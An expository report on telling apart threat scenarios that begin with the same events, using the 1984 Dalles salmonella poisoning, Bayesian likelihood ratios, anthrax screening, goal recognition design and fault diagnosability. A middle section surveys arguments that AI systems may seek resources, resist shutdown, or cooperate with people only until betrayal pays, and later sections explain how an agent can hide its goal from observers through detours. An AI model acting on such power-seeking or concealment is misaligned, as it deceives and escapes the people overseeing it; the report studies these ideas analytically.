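# Telling threat scenarios apart when they begin alike

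## What it means for two threats to look alike at first

Many threats begin with events that have more than one possible cause. An outbreak of food poisoning may come from a careless kitchen or from a poisoner, and troops who gather at a border may be there to train or to invade. Epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and computer security staff have to tell such threats apart, often while the harm continues. They care about how much an early observation can reveal about the threat they face, and how long they must act without knowing which threat it is.

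A 1984 outbreak in Oregon is a useful first example because the investigators recorded both their early explanation and the correct one.

### The outbreak in The Dalles

On 17 September 1984 the health department in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500 people, began receiving reports of gastroenteritis among people who had eaten at either of two restaurants. Four days later the state laboratory found *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, in a patient's stool sample. Reports from other restaurants followed, and on 25 September the department closed every salad bar in town.

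The figures come from a 1997 medical paper by Török, Tauxe and colleagues, *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*. They counted 751 cases. At least 45 people went to hospital and nobody died. The illness came in two waves, a small one from 9 to 18 September and a much larger one from 19 September to 10 October. Ten of the town's 38 restaurants had at least three customers with confirmed infections who had eaten at no other restaurant. Eight of those ten ran a salad bar, compared with three of the other 28.

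Investigators worked through the usual causes and were left with the staff. The water was clean, the ten restaurants shared no supplier or food item, and the faults that inspectors found in the kitchens were too minor to explain an outbreak of this size. On 18 January 1985, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, sent the state a preliminary report, which appears in the Congressional Record's *The Town That Was Poisoned* (1985). The CDC noted that at most of the affected restaurants some food handlers had fallen ill before the customers' exposure, and suggested that these handlers may have contaminated the salad bars. It saw no epidemiologic evidence of deliberate contamination, but admitted that it did not know where the handlers had caught the infection.

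Six weeks later, Weaver (1985), a congressman from Oregon, argued in *The town that was poisoned* that largely the same facts were evidence of sabotage. He pointed out that restaurants with no common supplier had suffered outbreaks at almost the same time. Most of the food handlers had fallen ill when the customers did, so they looked to him like victims. Guests at private banquets had stayed well, although the same staff had served them the same food. Weaver conceded that he had no direct evidence, but he drew attention to the followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in the county, ran a medical laboratory there and were in open conflict with the county authorities. According to Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, many people dismissed him as paranoid and prejudiced.

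He was right. The commune collapsed in 1985, and an account published by Oxford University Press traces the breakthrough to quarrels inside the group, during which the guru accused some of his lieutenants. Members confessed, and on 2 October 1985 investigators seized a sample of *Salmonella* Typhimurium from the commune's medical centre. Laboratory tests could not distinguish it from the outbreak strain. Turner and colleagues recount that the leaders had wanted to keep local voters at home during the county election of November 1984, and had sent teams to sprinkle the bacteria over salad bars and pour them into dressings. HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town* describes the restaurant poisonings as a test of what the bacteria could do.

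### Scenarios, openings and delays

A threat scenario describes who or what causes a harm and the sequence of events that leads to it. At least two scenarios could explain the outbreak in The Dalles: kitchen workers passed on an infection by accident, or commune members spread bacteria on purpose.

A shared opening is the observable events that two or more scenarios have in common before they differ. In The Dalles, it included the telephone calls, the positive stool samples and the link with salad bars. It also included the sick employees, because employees would have fallen ill whether they had started the outbreak or eaten from a poisoned salad bar at work.

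An indicator is an observable event or condition that analysts watch for as evidence about a scenario. One indicator in The Dalles was the order in which staff and customers fell ill, but it proved unreliable. In January 1985, investigators believed that food handlers at most of the restaurants had fallen ill first. By 1997, Török and colleagues had concluded that employees' symptoms generally did not precede customers' exposure.

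The point of divergence is the first observable event that is much more likely in one scenario than in another. It depends partly on who is observing. A diner at the next table could have seen a stranger tip brown liquid into the salad dressing, and Turner and colleagues relate that one of the poisoners poured so boldly that her companions feared discovery. The health investigators worked from interviews, inspections and stool samples, and they had no comparably clear evidence until the confessions and the seizure at the commune.

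The identification delay is the time from the first sign of trouble to a justified judgement about which scenario is under way. It was 380 days, counted from the first complaints to the seizure of the sample. Weaver had the right answer after about five months. Whether he was already justified in holding it is less clear, and depends on how strongly his facts supported it.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

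Probability theory has a standard way to weigh such facts. Let A and B be two scenarios and E an observation, and write P(A | E) for the probability of A given that E has occurred. Bayes' rule states that P(A | E) equals P(E | A) × P(A), divided by P(E). The same holds for B. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

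The left side is the odds between the scenarios after the observation. The first bracket is the odds before it, often called the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one scenario is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. The diagnostic value of an observation is how far it shifts the odds, so an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value.

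Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and then an event occurs that has a 99% probability in A and 95% in B. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 51%, however frightening the event is.

An alarming event may be little help in telling the two threats apart. The alarm is usually justified, but it comes from comparing them with a third possibility, that nothing is wrong. This table adds that possibility to the same example, using invented figures.

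| Possibility | Probability before the event | Probability of the event in this case | Probability after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 98% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Scenario A | 1% | 99% | 48.6% |
| Scenario B | 1% | 95% | 46.6% |

The chance that something is wrong has jumped from 2% to about 95%. The odds between A and B have barely moved.

Observing more events of this kind separates the two scenarios slowly. It would take 56 of them, all independent of one another, to move even odds to ten to one in favour of A, and events in a real crisis are seldom independent because one tends to bring on the next. A single event with a probability of 60% in A and 6% in B would move the odds as far. The absence of an expected event can also be more informative than its occurrence. If the event in the example does not happen, which has a probability of 1% in A and 5% in B, even odds become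 five to one in favour of B.

The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio, and they largely explain the first verdict in The Dalles. Török and colleagues observe that people generally assume food contamination is accidental, and that investigators rarely suspect a deliberate act. Suppose, for illustration, that one outbreak in 10,000 is deliberate, and that simultaneous outbreaks at ten restaurants without a common supplier are 100 times more likely under sabotage than under accident. The probability of sabotage then rises from 0.01% to about 1%, so an investigator could notice everything strange about the outbreak and still reasonably judge an accident more likely. Calling in the police is a separate decision, since even a 1% chance of a poisoner at large may justify it.

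Weaver considered facts from outside the restaurants: the commune's laboratory, threats by its leaders, and the illness of two county officials who had drunk water at the commune on 29 August. Those facts had little to do with how salmonella spreads, but they made sabotage far more probable in this county than in an average one.

The fact he stressed most was weaker evidence than he thought. He held that the healthy banquet guests undermined every innocent explanation. But the CDC investigators had already noted, in the letter printed in the Congressional Record, that banquet salad bars offered fewer dishes and that staff took them down soon after serving, which would have given the bacteria less time to multiply. The guests would also have stayed well under sabotage, because the poisoners went to the public salad bars. Both scenarios predict healthy banquet guests about equally well, so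 the likelihood ratio for that observation is near 1.

The laboratory results were more useful but also limited. Technicians examined 52 samples of the bacteria, including some from each of the ten restaurants, and found the same plasmid profile in all of them (plasmids are small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome). The strain also failed to ferment a sugar alcohol called dulcitol, which is true of only about 2% of comparable salmonellae. Ten unrelated kitchen accidents were very unlikely to have produced that result, but one contaminated shipment or one laboratory culture could have. The shipment became implausible only with the separate finding that the restaurants had no common supplier.

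### Detection, identification and attribution

People who ask what is going on in a case like this may be asking whether anything is wrong (detection), which scenario is under way (identification), or who or what carried out the act (attribution).

Epidemiologists detect an outbreak by comparing the number of cases with the number expected for that place and period, according to CDC's teaching case *Forensic Epidemiology Case Study III*. In The Dalles, a few days of telephone calls and one positive culture were enough to detect the outbreak, because the local health department had reported only 16 salmonella isolates from 1980 to 1983 and no cases in the first eight months of 1984.

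In the teaching case, according to the CDC, investigators who had spent more than six weeks in the field could neither prove nor rule out intent. Confessions later settled both identification (whether the outbreak was deliberate) and attribution (who was responsible), but these are separate problems. At one restaurant, the shifts of a single infected salad maker closely matched the dates on which customers had caught the disease. If investigators had proved that this worker brought in the bacteria, they would have known who was responsible at that restaurant but not whether it was an accident. A vial of culture under a salad bar would have been strong evidence of sabotage but would not have shown who was responsible.

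Which question needs an answer depends on the decision. The health department could close the salad bars without knowing how the bacteria had got there, and new cases fell sharply afterwards. Some of the CDC's other recommendations rested on the accident scenario. Keeping infected staff away from work and improving kitchen hygiene would have done little to stop a second attack by people posing as customers. The town was to some extent lucky that no second attack on that scale came. Turner and colleagues attribute this partly to increased scrutiny from health officials and partly to the group's own difficulties, including its failed plan to register thousands of homeless people as voters.

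### Origins in the study of surprise attack

Much of the thinking on this subject comes from military intelligence. The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis* traces the systematic use of indicators in the United States to two surprises, the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950. In 1954 the government set up a National Indications Center, whose staff kept lists of events that might precede an attack.

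The classic study of such a failure is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter. She distinguished signals, or clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials had plenty of signals in 1941, but they also had a great deal of material that pointed elsewhere, and the signals stood out clearly only after the attack had shown which ones mattered.

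Noise is one reason warnings fail. Another is that an observer can detect a signal clearly but be unable to tell which threat it indicates. In early December 1941, American codebreakers read Japanese orders to several embassies and consulates to destroy their codes. The orders were a strong sign that war was close, but they were little help in predicting whether Japan would attack Malaya, the Philippines or Hawaii first, because it had reason to give such orders in every case.

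Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency, made this second difficulty central to his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He argued that evidence consistent with every hypothesis supports none of them over the others. He compared such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly narrows down the illness. His method for comparing hypotheses therefore has analysts delete evidence without diagnostic value, a step listed in Niemoczynski's *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025). Niemoczynski objects that Heuer reduces analysis to psychology and neglects its logic. That may be a fair criticism of the method as a whole, but the point about diagnostic value follows directly from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on psychology.

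Consistency is a cruder test than the likelihood ratio, because an observation can be consistent with two scenarios and still be far more probable in one of them. For example, the finding that ten restaurants had the same strain and no common supplier did not contradict the theory that food handlers were to blame. An analyst who asked only whether the facts were consistent with both explanations might have discarded that finding, which was some of the best evidence available before the commune collapsed.

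## Why different threats begin with the same events

Early observations can fail to separate two threats for at least five reasons. Different aims may require the same first steps. An actor may build a capability before deciding how to use it. The observer's methods may be too coarse to detect a real difference. An actor may copy the signs of another scenario. The actor may also not have chosen between the scenarios yet, so there is no choice to detect. This report groups the causes this way for convenience, not on the basis of an established theory, and they often occur together.

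### Shared means

Almost everyone needs money, so a person who saves it reveals little about what it is for. Similarly, an intruder who breaks into a computer network reveals little about their goal, since spies and extortionists both need access first.

The general version of this argument comes from work on AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Nobody would have to program the tendencies in. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, being destroyed or disabled stops a system from making further progress towards almost any objective.

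Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the idea instrumental convergence. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal, which it wants for its own sake. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names survival, the preservation of present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, might go on acquiring resources to check its count again and again, if it had no better use for them.

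In Bostrom's discussion, an AI that values human welfare and an AI that values only calculating digits of pi might both cooperate with people for as long as cooperation helped the second AI calculate more digits. Their behavior would differ once the second AI expected to calculate more by destroying humanity. Similar reasoning suggests that misuse of an AI system and misalignment could begin with the same events.

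Several philosophers reject Bostrom's inference that agents will pursue something because it would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to go after it because he values his time more. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that agents have several goals. He has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences.

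Gallow also tests the thesis in a mathematical model. He imagines an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for it. In any single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act. But he finds that, overall, the agent is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources, since hoarding would delay the delivery.

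Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He finds some truth in it but concludes that it may be of limited help in prediction, because an observer who does not know what an agent wants often cannot tell which of its options would give it more power. He expects the claim to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

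These objections weaken forecasts about AI more than they weaken the explanation of shared openings. Two threats can begin alike if both actors need the same first step, whatever most other possible agents would do. The objections also suggest what to look for. If nearly every goal led to hoarding, hoarding would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would reveal almost nothing. If Gallow is right that many goals make hoarding pointless, an agent that goes out for milk and starts to hoard has probably acquired some other goal. Thorstad's bank example suggests that degree matters too. Most people want money but few will rob for it, so how much an actor acquires, and what it sacrifices to get it, can be more informative than the fact that it wants more.

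### Preparation for several purposes

A single actor may also build something that serves many aims and choose between them later. The commune near The Dalles had a medical laboratory. A laboratory that can grow bacteria to diagnose patients can also grow them to poison people, so the laboratory was a reason for suspicion, but a community that treated its own sick would be expected to have one. An army that trains near a border gains an ability to invade whether or not its government plans to.

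It is often rational to prepare in this way when the future is uncertain. Thorstad sets out a formal version of the argument, a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power that an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward from the best course of action starting in s, and R(s) is the reward the agent already gets for being in s. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The first bracket keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power therefore measures how well the agent could do from its present position, averaged over the goals it might have.

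The theorem compares two positions, one of which offers at least a copy of every future available from the other. Across all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, the position with more futures has more power at least as often as it has less. For example, suppose one door leads to a single room, where the agent must stay, and a second door leads to a choice of two rooms. If three different rewards are divided among the three rooms, the best one is behind the second door in four of the six possible arrangements. An agent that has to pick a door before it learns the rewards should usually pick the second door.

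Turner and colleagues infer that most agents would avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad objects that this depends on how the modeller counts states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now tend to enter Dreamland. He argues that if this seems absurd, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The objection is convincing against predictions about a particular agent, but it does less to weaken the more modest claim that someone unsure of their future aims has a reason to prefer a flexible capability. Gallow's separate finding of a bias towards later choices gives that claim some support.

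Analysts therefore have to assess an actor's capabilities separately from its intentions. A step that keeps many uses open is weak evidence of purpose. The evidence is stronger when the step rules out some of those uses, because the actor has given something up. If a medical laboratory stops accepting patients' samples and grows large volumes of one strain, it has abandoned most of its medical uses, and the remaining explanations are fewer and more worrying.

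### Coarse observation

Inhalational anthrax, which affects the lungs, can look like influenza to a doctor because it begins with similar symptoms. This early phase may last from several hours to several days (*Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*), and the illness then progresses rapidly to severe pneumonia and septic shock. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to addresses in the United States. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, eleven of them the inhalational form, and five of those eleven died (Zepf, *Distinguishing Anthrax from Other Respiratory Illnesses*, 2003). Several of the patients saw a doctor before they became fatally ill and were diagnosed with influenza (Patient Care, *Clinical Consultation*, 2005).

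Researchers then compared the two diseases symptom by symptom. Relias Media's *Flu or anthrax?* gives symptom rates that the CDC collected for the first ten inhalational cases and for influenza. *Accuracy of screening for inhalational anthrax after a bioterrorist attack* (Nathaniel Hupert and colleagues, 2003) compares 28 cases of inhalational anthrax from 1920 to 2001 with 4,694 cases of influenza and other viral respiratory disease, and calculates likelihood ratios. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours anthrax and one below 1 favours a viral infection.

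| Symptom or sign | First ten anthrax cases of 2001 | Influenza | Likelihood ratio in the wider review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 20% | 64–84% | 0.2 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 80% | 12% | 5.1 |
| Shortness of breath | 80% | 6% | 5.3 |
| Runny nose | no rate given | no rate given | 0.2 |
| Abnormal sounds in the lungs | no rate given | no rate given | 8.1 |

Fever and cough were common in both anthrax and influenza and did not reliably separate them. The clearest markers of anthrax, according to CIDRAP's *Study offers guidance for telling anthrax from influenza*, were neurological symptoms other than headache, such as confusion, blurred vision and dizziness. Hupert and colleagues could not calculate a ratio for these symptoms, presumably because none of the viral cases had them.

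The figures are approximate. The rates for shortness of breath imply a likelihood ratio of about 13, but the wider review found 5.3. Ten patients are too few for a precise rate, and Relias Media reports seven patients with shortness of breath in one place and 80% in another. Each symptom favours the same disease in both comparisons, and that conclusion is safer than the exact figures.

Combining symptoms works better than relying on one. Zepf describes a scoring system that Kuehnert and colleagues at the CDC developed from the 11 inhalational anthrax cases and 2,203 patients with influenza-like illness. A score of four or more would have identified all 11 anthrax patients and excluded 96% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 25. However, the researchers tested the score on the same patients they had used to build it, which tends to overstate its accuracy. A similar score for the pneumonia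 phase identified nine of the 11 and excluded 81% of ordinary pneumonia cases, a ratio of only about 4.

Even a ratio of 25 may not be enough, because anthrax is so rare. Federal Occupational Health's *Flu or Anthrax?* (2001) compared the 21 confirmed or suspected anthrax cases known by early November with more than 100,000 hospital admissions for influenza each year. If doctors applied the score to 11 people with inhalational anthrax and 100,000 with influenza-like illness, it would flag all 11, along with about 4,000 who did not have anthrax. For a postal worker whose chance of anthrax was already 1%, a positive score would raise it to about 20%. *Clinical Issues in the Prophylaxis, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Anthrax* (Bell, Kozarsky and Stephens, 2002) therefore sensibly recommends that doctors ask about risks such as work for the postal service.

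Blood tests can distinguish diseases that have similar symptoms. Bell and colleagues report that anthrax bacteria grew in the first blood cultures of all eight patients who had not yet taken antibiotics. But a laboratory test is not always more informative than asking a patient about symptoms. One antibody test detected 98.6% of cases but also gave a positive result in about 20% of people without the disease. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 5, roughly the same as for vomiting, so laboratories added a second test to confirm the result. The antibodies also take at least ten days to appear.

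Testing everyone with a fever would be wasteful. King County's health department advised doctors to consider blood cultures only for patients who had flu-like symptoms and either signs of sepsis or a suspicious exposure. Checking for these first limits how many patients get the expensive test, which measures something that differs between the two diseases.

### Imitation

Unlike viruses, people often change their behaviour to mislead investigators. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation for analysts, warns that targets learn the indicators and adapt. The poisoners in The Dalles walked up to salad bars as any customer would, a disguise that took almost no effort.

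A reassuring sign becomes less informative when dangerous actors imitate it. Suppose 90% of harmless actors and 10% of dangerous actors show the sign, so harmless actors are nine times as likely to show it. If half of the dangerous actors learn to show it as often as harmless actors do, 50% of dangerous actors show it, and the ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. If all of them learn to, the ratio falls to 1 and the sign no longer helps distinguish the two groups.

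Dangerous actors have a reason to copy a sign of harmlessness if they would gain more from seeming harmless than they would lose by copying it. A sign that anyone can easily produce is therefore likely to lose its value once dangerous actors know that observers rely on it. Even a sign that is hard to produce is protected only if dangerous actors would have to give up more to produce it than harmless ones would. An unannounced inspection may take an honest laboratory an afternoon, but it could ruin a poisoner's whole plan.

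The same reasoning applies to signs of guilt that an actor wants to hide. The presentation lists indicators of an illegal drug laboratory, including covered windows, exhaust fans that run in cold weather and large purchases of chemicals such as acetone. A drug maker who has read the list can easily uncover some of the windows. He would find it much harder to do without the chemicals, although he could buy them in small amounts from different shops.

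Bostrom describes an unusual way for an artificial agent to send a signal that is hard to fake. An agent may miss out on useful deals because others don't trust it to keep its promises. It could respond by making keeping them one of its final goals and letting others verify the change. A promise alone would be easy to make, but an agent that had really altered its goals in this way would have a reason to keep its word later, even when breaking it would otherwise benefit it.

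Sometimes a weaker actor has reason to imitate a more dangerous one. In *Risks and Riddles*, published in Smithsonian magazine, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, discusses the failure of American intelligence over Iraq's supposed nuclear and chemical weapons. He suggests that analysts might have asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his local enemies more than the United States, and so might boast of weapons he did not have. Analysts need to consider whom a signal is meant for, because American officials may mistake a boast aimed at a neighbour for an admission.

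### An open future

In his essay for Smithsonian magazine, Treverton distinguishes between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody has found it. The number of missiles the Soviet Union had was a puzzle, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to answer such questions. A mystery has no definitive answer yet, because the outcome depends on future interactions among many factors.

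Malcolm Gladwell, whom the blog Isegoria quotes, illustrates the difference between a puzzle and a mystery with two questions about the wars of the 2000s. Osama bin Laden's hiding place was a puzzle because a source close to him could reveal it. What would happen in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein was a mystery. Treverton uses the example of an oil field. It contains a certain amount of oil, but how much people will extract depends partly on future prices.

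A threat is open in this sense when the actor has not decided, or when the decision depends on events that have not happened. Suppose a ruler will attack a neighbour if talks next month fail, and the talks have a 40% chance of failing. A spy who could read every document in the palace, and even the ruler's mind, should still put the chance of an attack at 40%. With better information, other observers could learn what the spy knows, but they could not learn more until the talks end.

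Treverton does not always apply the distinction consistently. He calls the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, because the clues were hidden among too many other threats. But the hijackers had a plan before that morning, so by his definition at least part of the question already had an answer. Having too much information is a different problem from having no answer to find. A better search of the existing reports might have helped with the warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix, which Treverton notes went unexplored, but it could not have revealed a decision that nobody had yet made.

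When the future is open, an analyst can still identify what the outcome depends on. In the example of the ruler, the analyst would follow the talks closely and prepare for both results. The defender may also be able to change the outcome. Treverton points out that the hijackers chose their method because they had found gaps in aviation security, and that the threat from terrorists therefore depends partly on their target. Closing a gap may prevent an attack or push the attackers towards another method, so a forecast can turn out wrong because it prompted a new defence.

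### Why the causes need different remedies

Better sensors help most when observation is too coarse, because the difference already exists and the observer only has to measure it. A blood culture can distinguish anthrax from influenza before the symptoms do. Better sensors are much less reliable against imitation, since they may only show a good copy of a reassuring sign in more detail. The observer then needs signs that a dangerous actor would find hard to produce. Neither remedy helps when the future is still open, because neither can detect a decision that an actor has not made. The ruler who is waiting for the talks, for example, may have nothing to hide yet.

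Different threats can begin with the same events because they require the same means and preparation. Analysts cannot tell an actor's aim from more evidence that it has money, network access or a laboratory if every aim they are considering requires those things. They have to work out in advance which later or more specialised steps only one of those aims would require, and then look for those steps.

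Mistaking one cause for another can waste much effort. Treverton believes that American intelligence concentrated on the technical details of Iraq's weapons when it should also have asked how Saddam Hussein was thinking. In The Dalles, a careless worker or a poisoner could have spread identical bacteria, so better laboratory tests could not have revealed intent, and investigators needed evidence about people to establish it.

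## How long the uncertainty must last

Slow or careless observers cause part of the delay in identifying a threat, but even a perfect observer would face some delay. If two plans have the same first ten steps, nobody can tell them apart before the eleventh. Computer scientists, engineers and statisticians have worked out how long this unavoidable delay lasts under different assumptions about what the observer can see.

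### When every action is visible

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) uses the example of an airport whose staff want to know which passengers are heading for domestic flights and which for international ones, and models the terminal as a grid of squares. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the squares coordinates. A passenger enters at (2, 0), in the middle of the bottom row, and moves one square at a time. One gate is at (0, 4), in the top left corner, and the other is at (4, 4), in the top right. The staff see every move and know that passengers take a shortest route.

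Both gates are six steps away, and every shortest route takes four steps up and two sideways towards the chosen gate, in some order. A passenger who has only walked up could be heading for either gate, and the first sideways step shows which. Since there are only four steps up, the uncertainty can last for four steps at most.

Keren and colleagues call this number the worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd. It is the length of the longest sequence of steps that can begin both a best plan for one goal and a best plan for another:

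wcd(G₁, G₂) = max { n : some best plan for G₁ and some best plan for G₂ have the same first n steps }

They prove that once an agent has taken more than wcd steps, at most one of the listed goals fits its behaviour. If none does, the agent has a goal that is not on the list or is not taking a shortest route.

The measure is deliberately pessimistic. Of the 15 shortest routes to the left gate, five turn left immediately and only one goes all the way up first. A passenger choosing among them at random would average about 1.3 ambiguous steps. That average is a reasonable guide to people who don't care whether anyone is watching, but someone who does care will walk all the way up before turning left.

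The staff can shorten the delay by changing the building. A single barrier between (2, 0) and (2, 1) forces every passenger to turn left or right immediately, which cuts the wcd from 4 to 0. Nobody has to walk further, because each gate still has a route of six steps. A hospital can get a similar benefit by storing opioids in a room with nothing else in it, since nobody would then go in for bandages.

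An agent can hide its goal for longer by taking a detour. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) let passengers take up to two steps more than necessary, and the wcd, the most steps a passenger can take before the goal is clear, rose from 4 to 6. Suppose a passenger has taken n steps and is d₁ steps from the left gate and d₂ from the right. Both gates remain possible only if n + d₁ and n + d₂ are each at most 8, the six necessary steps plus two extra. The gates are four squares apart, so d₁ + d₂ is at least 4. Adding the two conditions gives 2n + 4 ≤ 16, so n is at most 6.

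The single barrier no longer helps. A passenger can step right, up and left to return to the middle column just beyond the barrier, then walk up three more squares. After these six steps, both gates are still two steps away. Keren and colleagues needed three barriers to bring the wcd back to 0.

In this grid, concealing the goal for two more steps makes the walk two steps longer. Detours also take time or money, or add risk, for real adversaries, so a defender can estimate how long an adversary could conceal its goal from how much delay it could tolerate. A detour can postpone some requirements but cannot remove them. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses the term "landmarks" for facts or actions that every successful plan for a goal must include. A landmark that belongs to only one goal is therefore good evidence of that goal,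 although it may come too late to be useful.

People also stray from the shortest route without meaning to hide anything. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a machine learning model to predict the wcd of a layout from a description of how its users behave, then used the predictions to choose layout changes. Experiments with human subjects indicated that the redesigned layouts made people's goals easier to recognise. This helps with ordinary human error but is less reassuring about an adversary who learns the new layout and adapts.

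Changes to an environment can also help keep a goal hidden. In the original grid, a passenger can reveal the goal by turning at the first step. Pozanco and colleagues found that removing four moves kept the goal hidden for at least four steps, whichever shortest route the passenger chose. They were trying to protect privacy, but an attacker with some control over the environment could use the same method.

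### When some events are hidden

Cameras rarely cover everything. When Keren and colleagues left gaps in the airport's coverage, the wcd rose from 4 to 5, because a passenger could walk up four squares and then turn into a square without a camera. The staff could not see this turn, which distinguished the two goals.

Engineers face a harder form of this problem when a machine develops a fault that no sensor detects directly. They want to know whether later readings will reveal the fault, and how soon. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues set out a general framework for such problems, which describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The observer knows this description but sees only some of the events, and the fault is one of the unseen events.

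A system is diagnosable if there is some number Δ such that an observer can always recognise a fault within Δ steps of its occurrence and never reports a fault that has not happened. Cassez (2009), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, states the condition in terms of traces, where a trace is the part of a history that the observer can see:

{ traces of histories with a fault at least Δ steps ago } ∩ { traces of histories without a fault } = ∅

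The condition means that no history with a fault at least Δ steps old looks exactly like a history without a fault. It requires nothing of the observer before Δ steps have passed, so the observer may change their mind several times in that time. A system is not diagnosable if, for every Δ, some history with a fault that old looks exactly like a fault-free one. The observer cannot tell such a pair apart by waiting longer, because the two histories continue to match.

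An example from Cassez shows how small the difference can be. A machine emits a signal *a* and later a signal *b*. In normal operation, *b* comes within 3 time units of *a*. A fault can occur only more than 3 units after *a*, and *b* then follows no later than 6 units after *a*. An observer with a clock can recognise the fault within 3 units after it occurs, because only a fault can make *b* late.

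Now suppose the fault can occur as early as 2 seconds after *a*. The machine may break at 2.5 seconds and emit *b* at 2.7 seconds, but a healthy machine may also emit *b* then. Nothing visible happens afterwards, so the observer never finds out whether the machine broke. Without a clock, the observer could not recognise the fault in either version, because healthy and broken machines both emit *a* and then *b*.

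An observer of a diagnosable system with Q states never has to wait more than 2Q² steps after a fault to diagnose it. For ten states, the limit is 200 steps. If a fault in a ten-state system can stay hidden for longer than that, it can stay hidden forever, and the system is not diagnosable.

The proof uses two copies of the system, one with a fault and one without, that run side by side and produce the same observations. Two copies of a ten-state system can be in only 100 combinations of states. The proof also records whether the faulty copy took part in the latest move, which doubles the number to 200. If the copies match for more than 200 moves, they must have returned to an earlier combination, and they can repeat that loop forever. Cassez notes that a computer can also find the smallest sufficient delay for a given system, in time that grows only as a power of the system's size.

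Nobody has a complete list of states for a terrorist group or a foreign government, so observers cannot use the limit to predict how long identification will take. The argument about matching histories still applies, so before deciding to wait, they can ask whether any observation available to them could differ between the scenarios. In The Dalles, no number of further stool samples would have revealed intent, and the evidence for it came from a new source, the members of the commune.

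Designers can sometimes provide the missing observations in advance. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) point out that engineers often design a system's controls separately from its fault detection, which may make faults harder to diagnose. They propose designing the two together, as the airport staff might plan the positions of barriers and cameras together.

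Diagnosability is a strict standard because it ignores probability. A system fails it if even one innocent history looks exactly like a fault, even if that history would occur only once in a million years. An observer who can tolerate a small risk of error may therefore reach a useful judgement about a system that is not diagnosable.

### When observations are only probable evidence

Statisticians worked on this version of the problem during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the US Navy had told a captain named G. S. Schuyler to use a test that fixed the number of observations in advance. Schuyler told the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis that he thought better procedures existed. They took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

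Wald's test multiplies the odds between two scenarios by the likelihood ratio of each new observation and stops as soon as the odds favor either scenario strongly enough. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the observer can keep a running total of the evidence.

Suppose an event has probability p in scenario A and q in scenario B. When the event occurs, it adds ln(p/q) to the total. When it fails to occur, it adds ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. If A is the true scenario, the event occurs in a fraction p of cases, so the average addition per observation is

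D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two scenarios. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Starting from even odds, an observer who wants odds of R to 1 needs a total of ln R. The number of observations is therefore approximately

N ≈ ln R / D

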